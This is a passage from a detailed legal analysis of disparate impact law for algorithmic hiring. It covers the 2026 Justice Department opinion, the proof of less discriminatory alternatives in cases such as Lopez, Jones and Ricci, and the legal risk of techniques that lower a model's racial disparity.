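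To establish business necessity, an employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that tests and similar requirements are job related, and would limit liability to practices with "no plausible job-relatedness."

From the complaint onward, the plaintiff would have to show that the challenged practice, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity.

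If the employer using the fast-processing model has no evidence linking processing speed to sales, it should lose at step two under the 1991 statute. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's test, the same employer would probably win, because quick thinkers plausibly sell more and the employer could call the games an aptitude test.

| | Uniform Guidelines (1978) | 1991 statute, read with *Griggs* | Office of Legal Counsel (2026) |
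|---|---|---|---|
| What the employer must show | A validation study or a permitted substitute | The practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity | The practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose |
| Who loses if nobody has evidence about job performance | Employer | Employer | Usually the applicant |
| Duke Power's diploma and test requirements | Presumed discriminatory | Unlawful | Probably lawful |

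### How well the opinion fits the statute and *Griggs*

On July 1, 2026, a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes their objections. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has also barred practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, which is language about effects. They add that no other justice joined Scalia's concurrence, that *Callais* concerned race-based redistricting, and that the Office of Legal Counsel offered no evidence that the established reading pushes employers into race-based decisions.

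The rest of the statute gives the former officials more support. One stated purpose of the 1991 amendments to Title VII was to codify the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" from *Griggs* and the other Supreme Court decisions before *Wards Cove*. Presuming that tests are job related would also largely return to the applicant the burden of persuasion that the amendments placed on the employer.

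Congress also expressly required intent in one part of the same subsection, which makes a rule against hiring people who currently use illegal drugs unlawful only if the employer adopted or applied it with intent to discriminate. That exception would be odd if the whole disparate impact provision were already meant to detect hidden intent. A companion provision on damages distinguishes intentional discrimination from practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact.

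The business-necessity principle is also very hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, among other practices, are job related, but Duke Power lost *Griggs* over those same requirements. The company hoped to improve its workforce, which was a rational purpose, but the Supreme Court wanted evidence that the requirements were related to the work.

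The Office of Legal Counsel concedes that the lower courts in *Griggs* found no discriminatory intent. It answers that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, and that the trial court's finding was controversial, given Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its new tests. The company also kept segregated facilities until the workers complained to the EEOC. Although these facts make the finding hard to believe, the Supreme Court accepted it and ruled for the workers anyway. If liability had depended on intent, the obvious course would have been to reject the finding.

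The causation principle is much closer to existing law. The statute requires a "particular employment practice" that "causes" the disparity, and Congress left that part of *Wards Cove* in place. What counts as an outside factor remains an open question. If unequal schooling counts whenever it explains why fewer members of a group pass a test, *Griggs* would be decided differently on causation too.

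The worry about pressure has some basis. Raghavan and Kim describe vendors who retrain their models until the selection rates pass, which is a response to the numbers even if nobody judges an individual by race. But the claim that almost every practice triggers the problem is overstated. In the pymetrics data, adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in only about one position in ten, though that vendor was trying to avoid it and other tools may do worse. Even so, the guidelines' trigger excludes many small differences.

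The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the paperwork. It counts 34 essential documentation requirements for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity, and believes that this burden discourages employers from trying new methods. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, a professional body for people who design and study hiring tests, had already argued in December 2025 against rescinding the guidelines without a modernized replacement, saying that studying jobs and testing selection procedures helps employers as well as applicants (SIOP, 2025).

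The complaint is strongest for a small business that writes its own test and weaker for a vendor like pymetrics, which handles millions of applications and already stores every score. Such a vendor mainly lacks performance data on the people its clients hire, which the clients could supply.

The statute and precedent therefore support the former officials' view of business necessity better than the Office of Legal Counsel's. The constitutional question is less settled. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court warned that imposing liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions, and *Callais* suggests that the current justices are willing to narrow a law that Congress wrote in terms of results. The Office of Legal Counsel may be right about where the Court is heading, even though its test fits poorly with what Congress wrote in 1991.

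### Federal enforcement in late 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. The Justice Department presented the June 2026 opinion as a step in carrying out that order. Several changes followed:

- On June 30, the EEOC rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, according to Husch Blackwell.
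- OPM removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring.
- The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) repealed a set of rules for federal contractors, including the department's own copy of the guidelines, effective October 26.

The EEOC and the Justice Department have also proposed to rescind the guidelines themselves. Both proposals reached the White House for review on October 16, and the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* still listed them as pending in early December. The EEOC had included the rescission among ten regulatory actions planned for the coming year, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Until a final rule takes effect, the guidelines remain formally in force at the EEOC, although the Justice Department considers them unlawful.

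The EEOC split the rescission in two and left the recordkeeping part at an earlier stage, according to the law firm Seyfarth. On June 24, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork renewed approval for the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements through June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, advises federal contractors to treat their collection of applicants' race and sex data as fully in effect. Without those records, auditors can't calculate selection rates by group.

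If the guidelines are rescinded, employers and auditors will lose the official source of both the four-fifths rule and the presumption about unvalidated tests. Title VII will still require employers to prove job relatedness, because an agency cannot repeal a statute.

### The admissions case before the Supreme Court

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a case about admission to four selective Maryland middle schools. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), a group of parents claims that the district designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian American students. The policy does not mention race. Students enter a lottery based on test scores, and students at more affluent schools, which many of the Asian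 American students attend, need higher scores to qualify.

The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students made up at least as large a share of those admitted as of applicants. Dividing the first share by the second gives a version of the impact ratio. In the running example, group B makes up 40% of applicants and 33.3% of those who advance, so its ratio is 0.83. Dividing B's selection rate of 30% by the overall rate of 36% gives the same number. Under the lower courts' approach, a group whose ratio is 1 or more cannot win, whatever evidence it has about the policy's purpose.

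The parents brought a claim of intentional discrimination under the Constitution, so the Court need not address disparate impact under Title VII. It will decide whether people who allege intent must also show an overall disparity. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that the lower courts' rule would permit a great deal of deliberate discrimination. His wife was one of the lawyers who challenged the earlier ruling on which the ruling in this case relies. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the decision could affect how disparate impact works in employment. The decision would probably most directly affect employers who change a neutral tool to alter its results by race, since people who lose out could find it easier to sue.

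### Private suits and state law

Husch Blackwell advises employers not to rebuild their hiring practices around the June opinion, because it does not amend Title VII or bind federal courts. Applicants can still sue after filing a charge with the EEOC, once the agency dismisses the charge or has not acted on it within 180 days. Mobley's case against Workday is one such suit. The main practical change is that applicants can no longer expect much help from the federal government, which can investigate and obtain records that a private person cannot get before filing suit.

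States can also enforce their own laws, some of which go further than Title VII. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using artificial intelligence in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating based on a protected trait. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for such a trait. California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025, including claims of disparate impact. Under those rules, evidence of whether an employer tested its system for bias is relevant to a claim or defense, as are the quality of the testing, its results and the employer's response to them.

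## What must be proved to establish a less discriminatory alternative?

An employer that has justified its hiring algorithm can still lose at step three. Say the vendor in the running example has shown that its model predicts sales, so the employer wins on business necessity even though the model advances 40% of group A and 30% of group B. A rejected applicant now needs evidence about some other method. Suppose her expert trains a rival model that also advances 720 people, but 456 from group A (38%) and 264 from group B (33%), for an impact ratio of 0.87. To win with that model, she has to show that:

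- it is a specific practice that a court can compare with the employer's;
- it produces a smaller disparity;
- it serves the employer's legitimate needs as well as the current model does;
- it was available to the employer;
- the employer refuses to adopt it.

The U.S. Code explicitly states only one of the requirements, that the employer refused to adopt the alternative. It leaves the concept of an "alternative employment practice" to older case law. Courts worked out the other requirements and still disagree about parts of them.

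### Forty to fifty failures

Plaintiffs almost never get through the list. King and Wang, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative* (2023), found forty to fifty cases in which plaintiffs tried to prove an alternative and none in which they succeeded. Both are lawyers at Littler Mendelson, a firm that represents employers, yet they regard this record as a failure of the law. They conclude that putting the burden on plaintiffs has not led employers to adopt less discriminatory methods. (Court decisions would not reveal an employer that settled or quietly changed its test, so some lawsuits may have done more good than the count suggests.)

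The cases they describe failed for different reasons:

| Case | Proposed alternative | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Contreras v. City of Los Angeles* (1981) | Oral interviews | Evidence of a smaller disparity, but none that interviews met the city's merit-hiring rules |
| *Gillespie v. Wisconsin* (1985) | Shorter essays, multiple choice or a commercial test | No supporting data |
| *Zamlen v. City of Cleveland* (1990) | Different scoring of a firefighter exam | The top woman ranked 334th, and the city hired about 40 people a year |
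| *Electrical Workers v. Mississippi Power & Light* (2006) | A cutoff of 150 instead of 180 | The employer showed that the higher cutoff picked more proficient workers and saved money |
| *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2022) | Another physical test for firefighters | Probably a smaller disparity, but the court thought it would burden the department more |

The Mississippi case most resembles a dispute over hiring software because the workers objected to the cutoff, not the test. Lowering a cutoff is easy and often raises the impact ratio. But the employer had figures for the value of the higher score, and an applicant who wants a lower cutoff will need figures too.

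### *Lopez*: general evidence was not enough

A 2016 decision by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, shows in more detail how a strong disparity case can fail at step three. In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence, Mass.*, Black and Hispanic police officers sued Boston and other Massachusetts employers over the exams for promotion to sergeant. Multiple-choice questions made up 80% of the score, and a rating of education and experience the rest. Boston promoted officers in rank order until it had filled its vacancies.

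| Boston exam | Black and Hispanic candidates promoted | Other candidates promoted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9 of 224 (4.0%) | 57 of 401 (14.2%) | 0.28 |
| 2008 | 1 of 213 (0.5%) | 25 of 291 (8.6%) | 0.05 |

Boston did not dispute the disparate impact. After an 18-day trial, the judge accepted testimony from the city's expert, psychologist James Outtz, that the exams were "minimally valid." The officers therefore had to show that there was a less discriminatory alternative.

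The plaintiffs offered evidence that oral interviews, assessment centers (where candidates respond to simulated situations) and banding (treating close scores as ties) generally produce less adverse impact than multiple-choice tests. The First Circuit found this convincing as a general matter. Outtz himself agreed that an assessment center could have made the exam more valid.

The officers had no evidence that any of these methods would have narrowed the gap in Boston in 2005 or 2008. Outtz thought the methods were unlikely to do so because so few jobs were open, with 26 vacancies for 504 candidates in 2008. If an employer with five openings and 5,000 applicants asked him to reduce adverse impact, he testified, "I'm just going home." The officers' own expert agreed that the result depended heavily on how many people the city promoted.

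The best local evidence came from Boston's 2002 exam, which included oral questions and an assessment center. The average gap between groups was smaller on the oral part than on the written part. But the exam as a whole had an impact ratio of 0.32, only slightly better than the 2005 exam's 0.28, and it cost $1.2 million to develop and run. On appeal, the officers' lawyers calculated that banding would have put more Black and Hispanic candidates within reach of promotion, but they had not shown at trial that the city would probably have promoted more of them.

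Outtz's argument could have been answered. If scores in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, the 2005 results imply a gap of about 0.68 standard deviations. If a different exam had halved that gap, about 15 of the 66 promotions would have gone to Black and Hispanic officers instead of 9, and the ratio would have risen to about 0.55. That is well below four-fifths, but step three requires only a smaller disparity. The officers needed an expert to estimate how much a particular exam would have narrowed the gap in scores, and the 2002 result suggests that it might not have narrowed it much.

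Even if the officers had won on liability, they would have needed the missing detail to collect back pay. Each would have had to show that he or she would probably have earned promotion under the alternative, and the First Circuit could not see how anyone could do that without naming the alternative.

The appeals court was also reviewing a trial judge's findings of fact, which it would overturn only for clear error. One of the three judges dissented because he thought Boston had not proved the exams valid. In his view, the officers should have won at step two, without having to prove a less discriminatory alternative.

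### *Jones*: a proposal that removed the cause

The plaintiffs did better at step three in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), which the First Circuit decided seven months later in an opinion by the same judge. From 1999 to 2006, Boston's police department tested the hair of thousands of officers, cadets and job applicants for drugs. More than 99% of the white people and more than 98% of the Black people tested negative. The impact ratio was about 0.99, far above four-fifths. But the gap was statistically significant, and the court had held in an earlier appeal that this was enough for step one.

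The ten plaintiffs, all Black, had tested positive for cocaine, which they swore they had not used. Nine lost a job or a job offer, and one received an unpaid suspension.

The city won step two without a trial. The great majority of results were negative, and nobody disputed their accuracy, so the test helped the department employ people who did not use drugs. The remaining issue was the officers' proposal to keep the hair test but follow each positive result with a series of random urine tests, and to punish only those who failed one of them.

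They had evidence on each element:

- **The department's needs.** The department already used random urine tests to monitor officers who had failed the hair test, admitted drug use and gone through rehabilitation. It could hardly call the method unreliable or too expensive.
- **The disparity.** Expert witnesses testified that Black people's hair, especially after some cosmetic treatments, is more likely to absorb drugs from the environment. Both sides accepted that urine tests were no more likely to give Black people false positives.
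- **The opportunity.** In 2003, the officers had given the department an affidavit in which their expert, Dr. Kidwell, proposed the combined method.

The First Circuit rejected the city's argument that the officers needed a new large-sample study to show how much the disparity would fall. It reasoned that if a jury believed that the hair test wrongly flagged some Black officers and that urine tests would clear them, the disparity had to shrink. The court compared this with an employer who selects workers by height. Replacing the height rule with a coin flip would obviously reduce the disparity between men and women, even without any calculation.

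The officers in *Jones* could explain what produced the gap, and their proposal removed that cause. Some challenges to hiring software could work the same way. If a résumé parser fails to read group B's files more often than group A's, a plaintiff should need little further proof that repairing it would narrow the gap. But an alternative ranking model moves many people up and down the list for reasons that may be hard to follow. An expert would have to run both models on the same applicants and count how many from each group advance, which requires the employer's data.

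In *Jones*, the appeals court held only that a reasonable jury could find the officers' alternative better, and sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether it was.

### When does an employer "refuse"?

Only the officers whom the department punished after receiving their affidavit in 2003 could continue. The others could not win at step three, because they had no evidence that the alternative was available any earlier.

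The First Circuit recognized that the word "refuses" can mean several things:

| Possible meaning | What it would mean for an applicant rejected by an algorithm |
|---|---|
| The employer knew that the alternative would work as well with less disparity | She must prove something close to intentional discrimination |
| Someone had proposed the alternative to the employer | She will usually lose, since few people propose a new model before applying |
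| The employer knew of the alternative as one of its options and did not choose it | The vendor's record of rejected models could decide the case |
| The alternative was available and the employer did not use it | She need not prove that the employer knew about it |

The court rejected the first meaning, because disparate impact does not require proof of intent. It did not choose among the others, which neither side had discussed. Both sides cited the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, which had held that plaintiffs must identify a workable alternative and give the employer a chance to adopt it. Another Seventh Circuit decision suggests that an employer has that chance whenever the alternative is available and the employer is free to adopt it. The First Circuit followed this approach "by default (rather than by decision)," so a later panel could reconsider it.

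The present tense of "refuses" causes a further problem. King and Wang point out that the Seventh Circuit quietly changed the word to "refused," as if the employer had one chance to say no. They suggest that an employer might go on refusing until the court enters judgment. That reading would help an applicant whose expert builds a rival model during the lawsuit. It might also let the employer avoid liability at step three by adopting the model before the trial ends.

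Employers usually get hiring software from another company. An employer can change its cutoff or switch vendors, but it normally cannot retrain the vendor's model. If a court asks what the employer was free to adopt, a better model that only the vendor could have built may not count as a less discriminatory alternative, unless the vendor is also a defendant, as Workday is in Mobley's case.

### From *Albemarle* to June 4, 1989

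How effective the alternative must be and how much its cost matters depend on the law as it existed on June 4, 1989, because Congress wrote that date into Title VII.

At first, several courts required employers to show that no less discriminatory alternative existed. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court held that a practice was a business necessity only if no acceptable alternative would serve the purpose equally well with less racial impact. Three other appeals courts had followed by 1974, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024).

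In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court said that once an employer has proved its tests job related, the complaining party may still show that other tests would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect. The Court added that this would be evidence that the employer was using its tests as a "pretext," or cover, for discrimination.

The Court had no need to discuss alternatives, because it found that Albemarle had not proved its tests job related. It also did not explain why evidence of pretext belongs in a claim that does not require intent. Lamber (1985), in *Alternatives to Challenged Employee Selection Criteria*, argued that nothing in the opinion limits alternatives to showing pretext. Alternatives can also help show that a test is only loosely connected to the employer's goal, or that the employer's interest in using that particular test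 is not very important. The *Lopez* court used alternatives similarly, reasoning that comparing two tests gives judges a better gauge of validity than debating one test's validity in the abstract.

In *Watson* (1988), four justices, one short of a majority, wrote that the cost and other burdens of an alternative help determine whether it would be "equally as effective" as the employer's practice. A majority adopted their formulation in *Wards Cove* on June 5, 1989.

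Congress responded to *Wards Cove* in the 1991 Act but did not define an alternative practice. It required plaintiffs to prove one "in accordance with the law as it existed on June 4, 1989," the day before that decision.

The law on June 4, 1989, was not clear. Lamber reported in 1985 that most courts required plaintiffs to prove that the alternative would serve the employer's purposes equally well. In 1990, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights described the rule before *Watson* and *Wards Cove* in nearly the same words. On cost, a 1985 decision about Los Angeles firefighters accepted cost-efficiency as a legitimate need, while *Lorillard* had held that an employer might have to bear some extra administrative expense to eliminate discrimination.

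Black and colleagues conclude that, at a minimum, an alternative need not perform identically to the employer's model and may add some cost. That seems right, but it does not help an applicant whose proposed model performs noticeably worse. Courts also still cite the *Watson* opinion on cost, as the First Circuit did in both *Lopez* and *Jones*.

For algorithms, the hard part is deciding how close an alternative's accuracy must be to the current model's. King and Wang found no court that had decided this. One option is to treat two models as equal unless the difference in accuracy is statistically significant. Suppose the current model is right about 70% of people and the alternative about 69%, each tested on a separate group. With 2,000 people in each group, z is about 0.7 and the models count as equal. With 50,000 in each, z is about 3.4 and the alternative counts as less accurate, though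 the difference is still one point. Large employers would then find it easier to reject alternatives only because they have more data.

A dispute over the lender Upstart raised the same issue. The company had agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model for approving loans. The monitor counted an alternative as viable if it performed within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's performance, and found several that did. Upstart replied that switching would unacceptably reduce accuracy, and the two sides never agreed on a test of viability. The monitor's search took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. An applicant suing over a hiring algorithm may likewise find that the model has changed by the time her expert has an alternative to compare with it.

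### The Justice Department's third principle

The Office of Legal Counsel proposed strict requirements for step three in its June 2026 opinion. A plaintiff would have to identify an available alternative, prove that it causes less disparity, and prove that it would achieve the employer's goals "just as well," taking cost and other burdens into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable," the employer would win.

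The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective. But the 1991 Act's clause on alternative practices refers to the law as it existed on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. Congress would have had little reason to choose that date if it had been content with what the decision said about alternatives. The Office says that the Act overrode the part of *Wards Cove* about the employer's burden of persuasion, but it cites the clause on alternative practices only as a sign that Congress accepted the concept, and it never mentions the date.

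The requirement can stand without *Wards Cove*. Lower courts already required alternatives to work equally well, and a plurality in *Watson* had raised cost in 1988. Requiring a specific alternative is also consistent with *Lopez*.

The "reasonably debatable" rule is much harder to defend. In an ordinary civil case, a plaintiff has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. In *Jones*, the First Circuit thought the question of whether urine tests would meet the department's needs was close enough to leave to a jury. Under the Justice Department's rule, the employer would win if the question was close. The Office of Legal Counsel cites no decision for the rule and derives it from the argument that disparate impact should reach only likely intentional discrimination.

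The opinion has better precedent for connecting alternatives with intent. *Albemarle*, which was part of the law on June 4, 1989, called them evidence of pretext. But so was *Griggs*, which imposed liability without intent. In *Jones*, the First Circuit considered both lines of precedent and refused to read step three as requiring proof that the employer meant to discriminate. Even Morenoff (2026), who calls the opinion's constitutional analysis "admirable," describes its proposals as "alterations" to the existing regime.

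The third principle would probably change fewer outcomes than the weaker business-necessity test, because plaintiffs were already losing at step three and some would now lose a little earlier.

### Who should look for alternatives?

In court, the complaining party has to find the alternative. Under section 3B of the Uniform Guidelines, though, an employer choosing between "substantially equally valid" procedures should use the one with less adverse impact. When an employer needs a validity study, the study should include an investigation of suitable alternatives. The employer should also investigate any procedure it is shown that has less adverse impact and substantial evidence of validity for the same job.

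This comes close to a duty to search, but it does not bind courts. King and Wang also see a conflict with *Furnco Construction v. Waters* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not require employers to use the hiring method that considers the most minority applicants. But *Furnco* concerned disparate treatment, so it does not settle what an employer must do about a disparate impact.

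Black and colleagues think that a less discriminatory algorithm of equal accuracy almost always exists, so they want the law to require companies to make a reasonable search for one before deploying a model with a disparate impact. In a lawsuit, the employer would have to show at step two that it had made this search, as part of proving business necessity. A plaintiff could still offer an alternative at step three if the search had missed one.

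A company would need ways to collect or infer applicants' demographic data, measure disparities before and after deployment, look for alternatives, and decide when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. How much searching is reasonable would depend on current research, competitors' practices, the company's resources and the size of the disparity. Some steps take little extra work. Developers already try many settings for a model to find the most accurate one, and they could compare disparities at the same time.

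The practical case for this duty is strong because the developer has the data, the code and the discarded models, and the applicant has none of them. King and Wang, who usually see these cases from the employer's side, also think it is futile to rely on plaintiffs who lack the information to improve a proprietary tool.

The best objection to requiring employers to address alternatives under "business necessity" is that the statute makes alternatives a separate route to liability and assigns the proof to the complaining party. The requirement would shift part of that burden to the employer. Black and colleagues answer that a practice is hardly necessary if something equally good would do less harm. They can cite *Lorillard* and a 2006 appeals court decision, *EEOC v. Dial Corp.*, which required an employer to show that other measures could not have produced the same result. Those decisions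 support the argument, but after 1991 most courts have left it to the plaintiff to prove alternatives.

It is also hard for a company to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The US housing department gave this as its reason for leaving the burden on plaintiffs in its 2013 rule on housing discrimination. The proposed duty partly avoids the difficulty, since a company would have to show only that it made a reasonable search. Judges would then have to decide what was reasonable, in a field where methods change every year.

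A search is also limited by its measure of performance, which may carry over the bias of past managers. Black and colleagues acknowledge this and would also require companies to justify how they define performance. Many employers worry that choosing a model for its effect on racial disparities could get them sued for intentional discrimination.

Finally, the duty could change what companies write down. Present law gives vendors an incentive not to look for alternatives, because finding and rejecting a better model creates evidence against their customers, while never looking leaves little evidence of a refusal. Black and colleagues would reverse that incentive by presuming that a company with no documented search process has failed in its duty. They think courts could adopt the duty under the existing statute and the EEOC could endorse it in guidance. Because the EEOC is now trying to rescind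 section 3B, the duty's supporters will have to persuade judges or state lawmakers instead.

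## Which lower-disparity algorithms may an employer lawfully adopt?

At step three, an applicant needs an alternative method that the employer could lawfully use. Suppose her expert keeps the vendor's model but sets a separate cutoff for each group, so that 36% of each group advances. The employer would still advance 720 people, now 432 from group A and 288 from group B. The impact ratio would be 1.0, but the expert's evidence would be useless in court because Title VII forbids separate cutoffs.

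### Separate cutoffs and adjusted scores

The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also codified disparate impact, added a ban on separate cutoffs at 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l). An employer may not set different passing scores, adjust anyone's score or "otherwise alter the results" of employment tests because of a trait that Title VII protects, such as race or sex.

King and Wang describe how the Chicago Fire Department, worried about a disparate impact suit, ranked white and Black candidates on separate lists so that Black firefighters would get a proportionate share of the promotions. In *Biondo v. City of Chicago* (2004), the Seventh Circuit wrote that the 1991 Act explicitly forbids this response.

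The Seventh Circuit also read the ban as covering separate cutoffs for groups whose scores predict job performance differently. Suppose the vendor finds that people from group B who score 0.45 do as well in the job as people from group A who score 0.50. Separate cutoffs would then select people with equal prospects, and might even make the selection more accurate. Under the court's reading, the employer still may not use them. It would have to rebuild the model so that a given score predicts the same job performance for everyone.

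Congress did not define "employment related tests." Games that measure processing speed look like tests, while a vendor might argue that a ranking of résumés is not one. That argument would rarely help, since an employer that treats two identical résumés differently because of race commits disparate treatment whether or not the ranking is a test.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

An employer has more freedom to make changes that apply to everyone, but its reasons and timing matter. The main authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which arose from exams that 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took in 2003 for promotion to lieutenant or captain.

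The city had paid a consulting firm, Industrial/Organizational Solutions, $100,000 to write the exams. The firm's staff interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty and surveyed most of them about their work, deliberately oversampling minority firefighters. They took the written questions from sources that the fire chief approved. Two of the three assessors on each oral panel came from minority groups. Under the union contract, the written exam counted for 60% of the score and the oral exam for 40%.

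| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58.1%) | 6 of 19 (31.6%), impact ratio 0.54 | 3 of 15 (20.0%), impact ratio 0.34 |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64.0%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%), impact ratio 0.59 | 3 of 8 (37.5%), impact ratio 0.59 |

The gap was wider at the top of the list. The city had eight lieutenant and seven captain vacancies, and its charter required it to fill each from the three highest scorers. No Black candidate ranked high enough for any of the 15 jobs.

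Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. After five meetings, the city's civil service board split two to two on whether to certify the results, so the city threw them out. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued for disparate treatment. New Haven answered that it had been trying to avoid disparate impact liability.

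The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, five to four. The majority reasoned that the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, which made the decision race-based, however good the city's intentions. The remaining question was whether the risk of a disparate impact suit could excuse that decision.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the firefighters argued that avoiding disparate-impact liability could never justify intentional discrimination, or could do so only if the exams had actually violated the law. The city argued that a good-faith belief in a violation was enough. The majority rejected all of these positions. It reasoned that employers would hardly ever try to comply voluntarily if they first had to be certain of a violation. If good faith were enough, they would drop lawful tests at the slightest hint of a disparity. The majority instead borrowed a rule from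 constitutional cases about government remedies for past discrimination. Under that rule, an employer may intentionally discriminate to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" to believe that it would otherwise be liable.

In *United States v. Brennan* (2011), as King and Wang quote it, the Second Circuit (the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont) said that a strong basis in evidence requires more than speculation, scattered statements or fear of a lawsuit. But the employer needs less evidence than a plaintiff would need to win.

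New Haven's exams had a large disparity, with every ratio far below four-fifths, and nobody disputed that this was enough for step one. The Supreme Court nevertheless called it "far from a strong basis in evidence" that the city would have been liable. Liability also required that the exams were not job related, or that the city had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative, and the disparity was not evidence of either.

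The evidence in the record supported the exams' job relatedness. The one outside witness who had both studied the exams in detail and worked as a firefighter thought the questions were relevant. The city had never asked the consulting firm for the technical report on validity that it was entitled to under their contract.

On alternatives, the city had three suggestions:

- **Different weights.** Counting the oral exam for 70% would have put two Black candidates within reach of promotion to lieutenant and one within reach of captain. The city had no evidence that this would pick officers equally well.
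- **Banding.** Rounding scores so that close ones tied would have put four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate in contention. The Court held that adopting banding after seeing the results, in order to make minority scores look higher, would itself violate the ban on adjusting scores.
- **An assessment center.** A rival consultant said that simulated emergencies might work better than the exams. Other evidence indicated that the city could not have used them for this round of promotions.

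Banding applies the same rule to every candidate, but here it would have been illegal because of when and why the city adopted it. Suppose an employer has used an algorithm to score the 2,000 applicants in the running example, and an auditor then reports an impact ratio of 0.75. If the employer throws out the scores because of that ratio and runs the same applicants through another model, it is in much the same position as New Haven, whose ratios were lower. To do this lawfully, it would need evidence that the original model was invalid or that an equally good alternative existed.

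### Changing the test for the next applicants

The *Ricci* majority was much more permissive about test design. It wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. It also described the consulting firm's oversampling of minority firefighters without expressing disapproval.

The Second Circuit had already taken a similar view in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). About 25,000 people applied to join the New York county's police force, and the county counted only nine of the 25 sections of its exam to lessen the exam's effect on minority candidates. Sixty-eight white, Latino and female applicants sued. The trial court found that the county had designed the exam with race in mind but scored everyone in a race-neutral way, according to the opinion on the legal database Leagle. The appeals court agreed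 that the applicants had no case because they had alleged neither intent to discriminate against them nor a disparate impact on them, as Public Personnel Law's *Reverse discrimination* (2010) explains.

The county's approach in *Hayden* resembles a developer's decision to drop inputs that widen a disparity. But the county chose which parts of the exam to count after people had taken it, and a court might be less likely to allow that after *Ricci*.

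The Second Circuit's *Mark Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013) came after *Ricci* and is the safer precedent. Maraschiello, a white police captain, had the top score on Buffalo's 2006 exam for inspector. The city had also hired a psychologist, who found that the job analysis behind the exam was nearly thirty years old. The city commissioned a new exam, partly because of lawsuits alleging discrimination, and gave it in 2008. Maraschiello chose not to take it, and the city promoted another white man, who had come second in 2006 and first in 2008.

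Maraschiello argued that the case was like *Ricci*, but lost. In a passage quoted by ICMA, an association of city and county managers, the court reasoned that Buffalo's "problem was the test itself," not one set of results. The decision gives some support to employers that replace a model between hiring rounds. It gives less support for choosing a model because of its racial results, since Buffalo was replacing an outdated exam and every candidate on both lists was white.

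### Five ways to narrow the gap

Developers can build a lower-disparity model in several ways, and the legal risk of each depends mainly on where in the process it uses the protected trait. The ratings below reflect court decisions so far and assume that the developer makes the change before scoring the applicants it will affect.

| Technique | Protected trait used in building the model? | Protected trait used in scoring applicants? | Legal objection |
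|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a feature | Not at all, or only to measure the gap | No | Weak |
| Change the prediction target | Not at all, or only to measure the gap | No | Weak |
| Retrain and choose the least disparate of equally accurate models | Yes, to compare models on past data | No | Fairly weak |
| Add a fairness penalty in training | Yes, throughout training | No | Moderate |
| Set a separate threshold for each group | Yes | Yes | Decisive |

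Dropping a feature is easiest to defend when it adds little to the predictions. If employment gaps lower women's scores but barely improve predictions, an employer that stops using them removes a barrier it could not have justified well. Dropping a feature that strongly predicts performance, only because it widens the disparity, is harder to defend. Black and colleagues report that the search for alternatives at the lender Upstart relied mainly on trying different combinations of features.

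There is often a business reason to change what a model predicts, apart from reducing disparity. Black and colleagues give the example of the Internal Revenue Service, where a model that predicted how much money an audit would recover had less disparate impact than one that predicted whether a taxpayer had committed fraud. The change required no new data. A hiring vendor could similarly predict first-year sales instead of resemblance to current staff, and might do so without considering anyone's race. A developer that tried twenty targets and kept the one with the smallest racial gap would face more legal risk.

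Retraining, by contrast, requires demographic data. The developer trains many models, discards the less accurate ones and uses the data to pick the one with the smallest disparity among the rest. Black and colleagues suggest adding disparity as a tiebreaker to the software that developers already use to choose among models. The finished model applies one rule to every applicant and has no access to race or sex, but the developer used data on race or sex in choosing that rule.

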